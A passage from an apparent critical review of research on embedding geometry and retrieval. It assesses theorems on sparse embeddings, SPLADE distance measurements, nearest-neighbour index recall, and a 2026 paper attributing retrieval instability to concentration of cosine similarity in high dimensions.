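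This result is weak evidence about the ranking that users see. Independent vectors of length 1 are typically 1.41 apart in high dimension, so the penalty puts documents that fail the filter at a distance of about 9.5, nearly seven times as far away as the rest. It doesn't change the distances among the documents that pass, which are still nearly equal, so choosing among the relevant documents is as hard as before.

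The third theorem concerns sparse embeddings, in which only a few of many thousands of entries are nonzero. It assumes that a few entries carry most of each vector's weight, and that the important entries of a query and a document overlap with at least some fixed probability. It also assumes that each entry is important with probability at most τ/d, for a constant τ. The proof treats a query's important entries as independent of a document's, in which case the probability of any overlap is at most τ²/d. This bound goes to zero as d grows, so the assumptions contradict each other at large d, and the theorem does not establish what happens there.

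The accompanying measurements are still informative. In 30,522-dimensional embeddings from the trained model SPLADE, the farthest document was on average 2.4 to 4.7 times as far from a query as the nearest, depending on the collection.

Lakshman and colleagues also measured how many of the ten true nearest neighbours each of two common search indexes found among a million synthetic vectors. On independent Gaussian vectors, both indexes missed more neighbours as the dimension rose, with losses already visible at 32 dimensions. On vectors in five clusters, both indexes kept finding the true neighbours. This supports the practical warning about approximate search, but finding the true nearest vectors is different from finding the relevant documents.

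### Instability in synthetic data

The June 2026 paper *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* bases its pessimistic conclusion on sets of 500 random vectors with between 2 and 10,000 dimensions, drawn from seven distributions. It uses no trained embeddings. As the dimension rose, the gap in cosine similarity between the best match and its competitors shrank, small changes to the vectors altered the list of results more often, and a simulated search for relevant items succeeded less often.

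Independent vectors with only positive values had a high average cosine similarity at every dimension because they shared a large common mean. Centring the features lowered this similarity.

The paper attributes the unstable results to the gap between the best matches, which shrinks roughly as 1/√d. The shrinking gap does not by itself explain the instability, because random noise that changes a query by a fixed percentage of its length changes each cosine similarity by an amount that also shrinks as 1/√d. At large d, this kind of noise therefore need not disturb the ranking more as d grows.

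Independent vectors also include no correct neighbour for a search to find, so the outcome changes when one stored vector is related to the query. Take 500 standard Gaussian vectors and create a query by adding independent unit-variance noise to every coordinate of one of them. The query's cosine similarity with that vector is about 0.71 at any large d. Its highest similarity with any of the other 499 is typically about 0.8 at d = 10, but only 0.1 at d = 1,000 and 0.03 at d = 10,000. A search by cosine similarity therefore often returns the wrong vector at d = 10 but almost never at d = 1,000.
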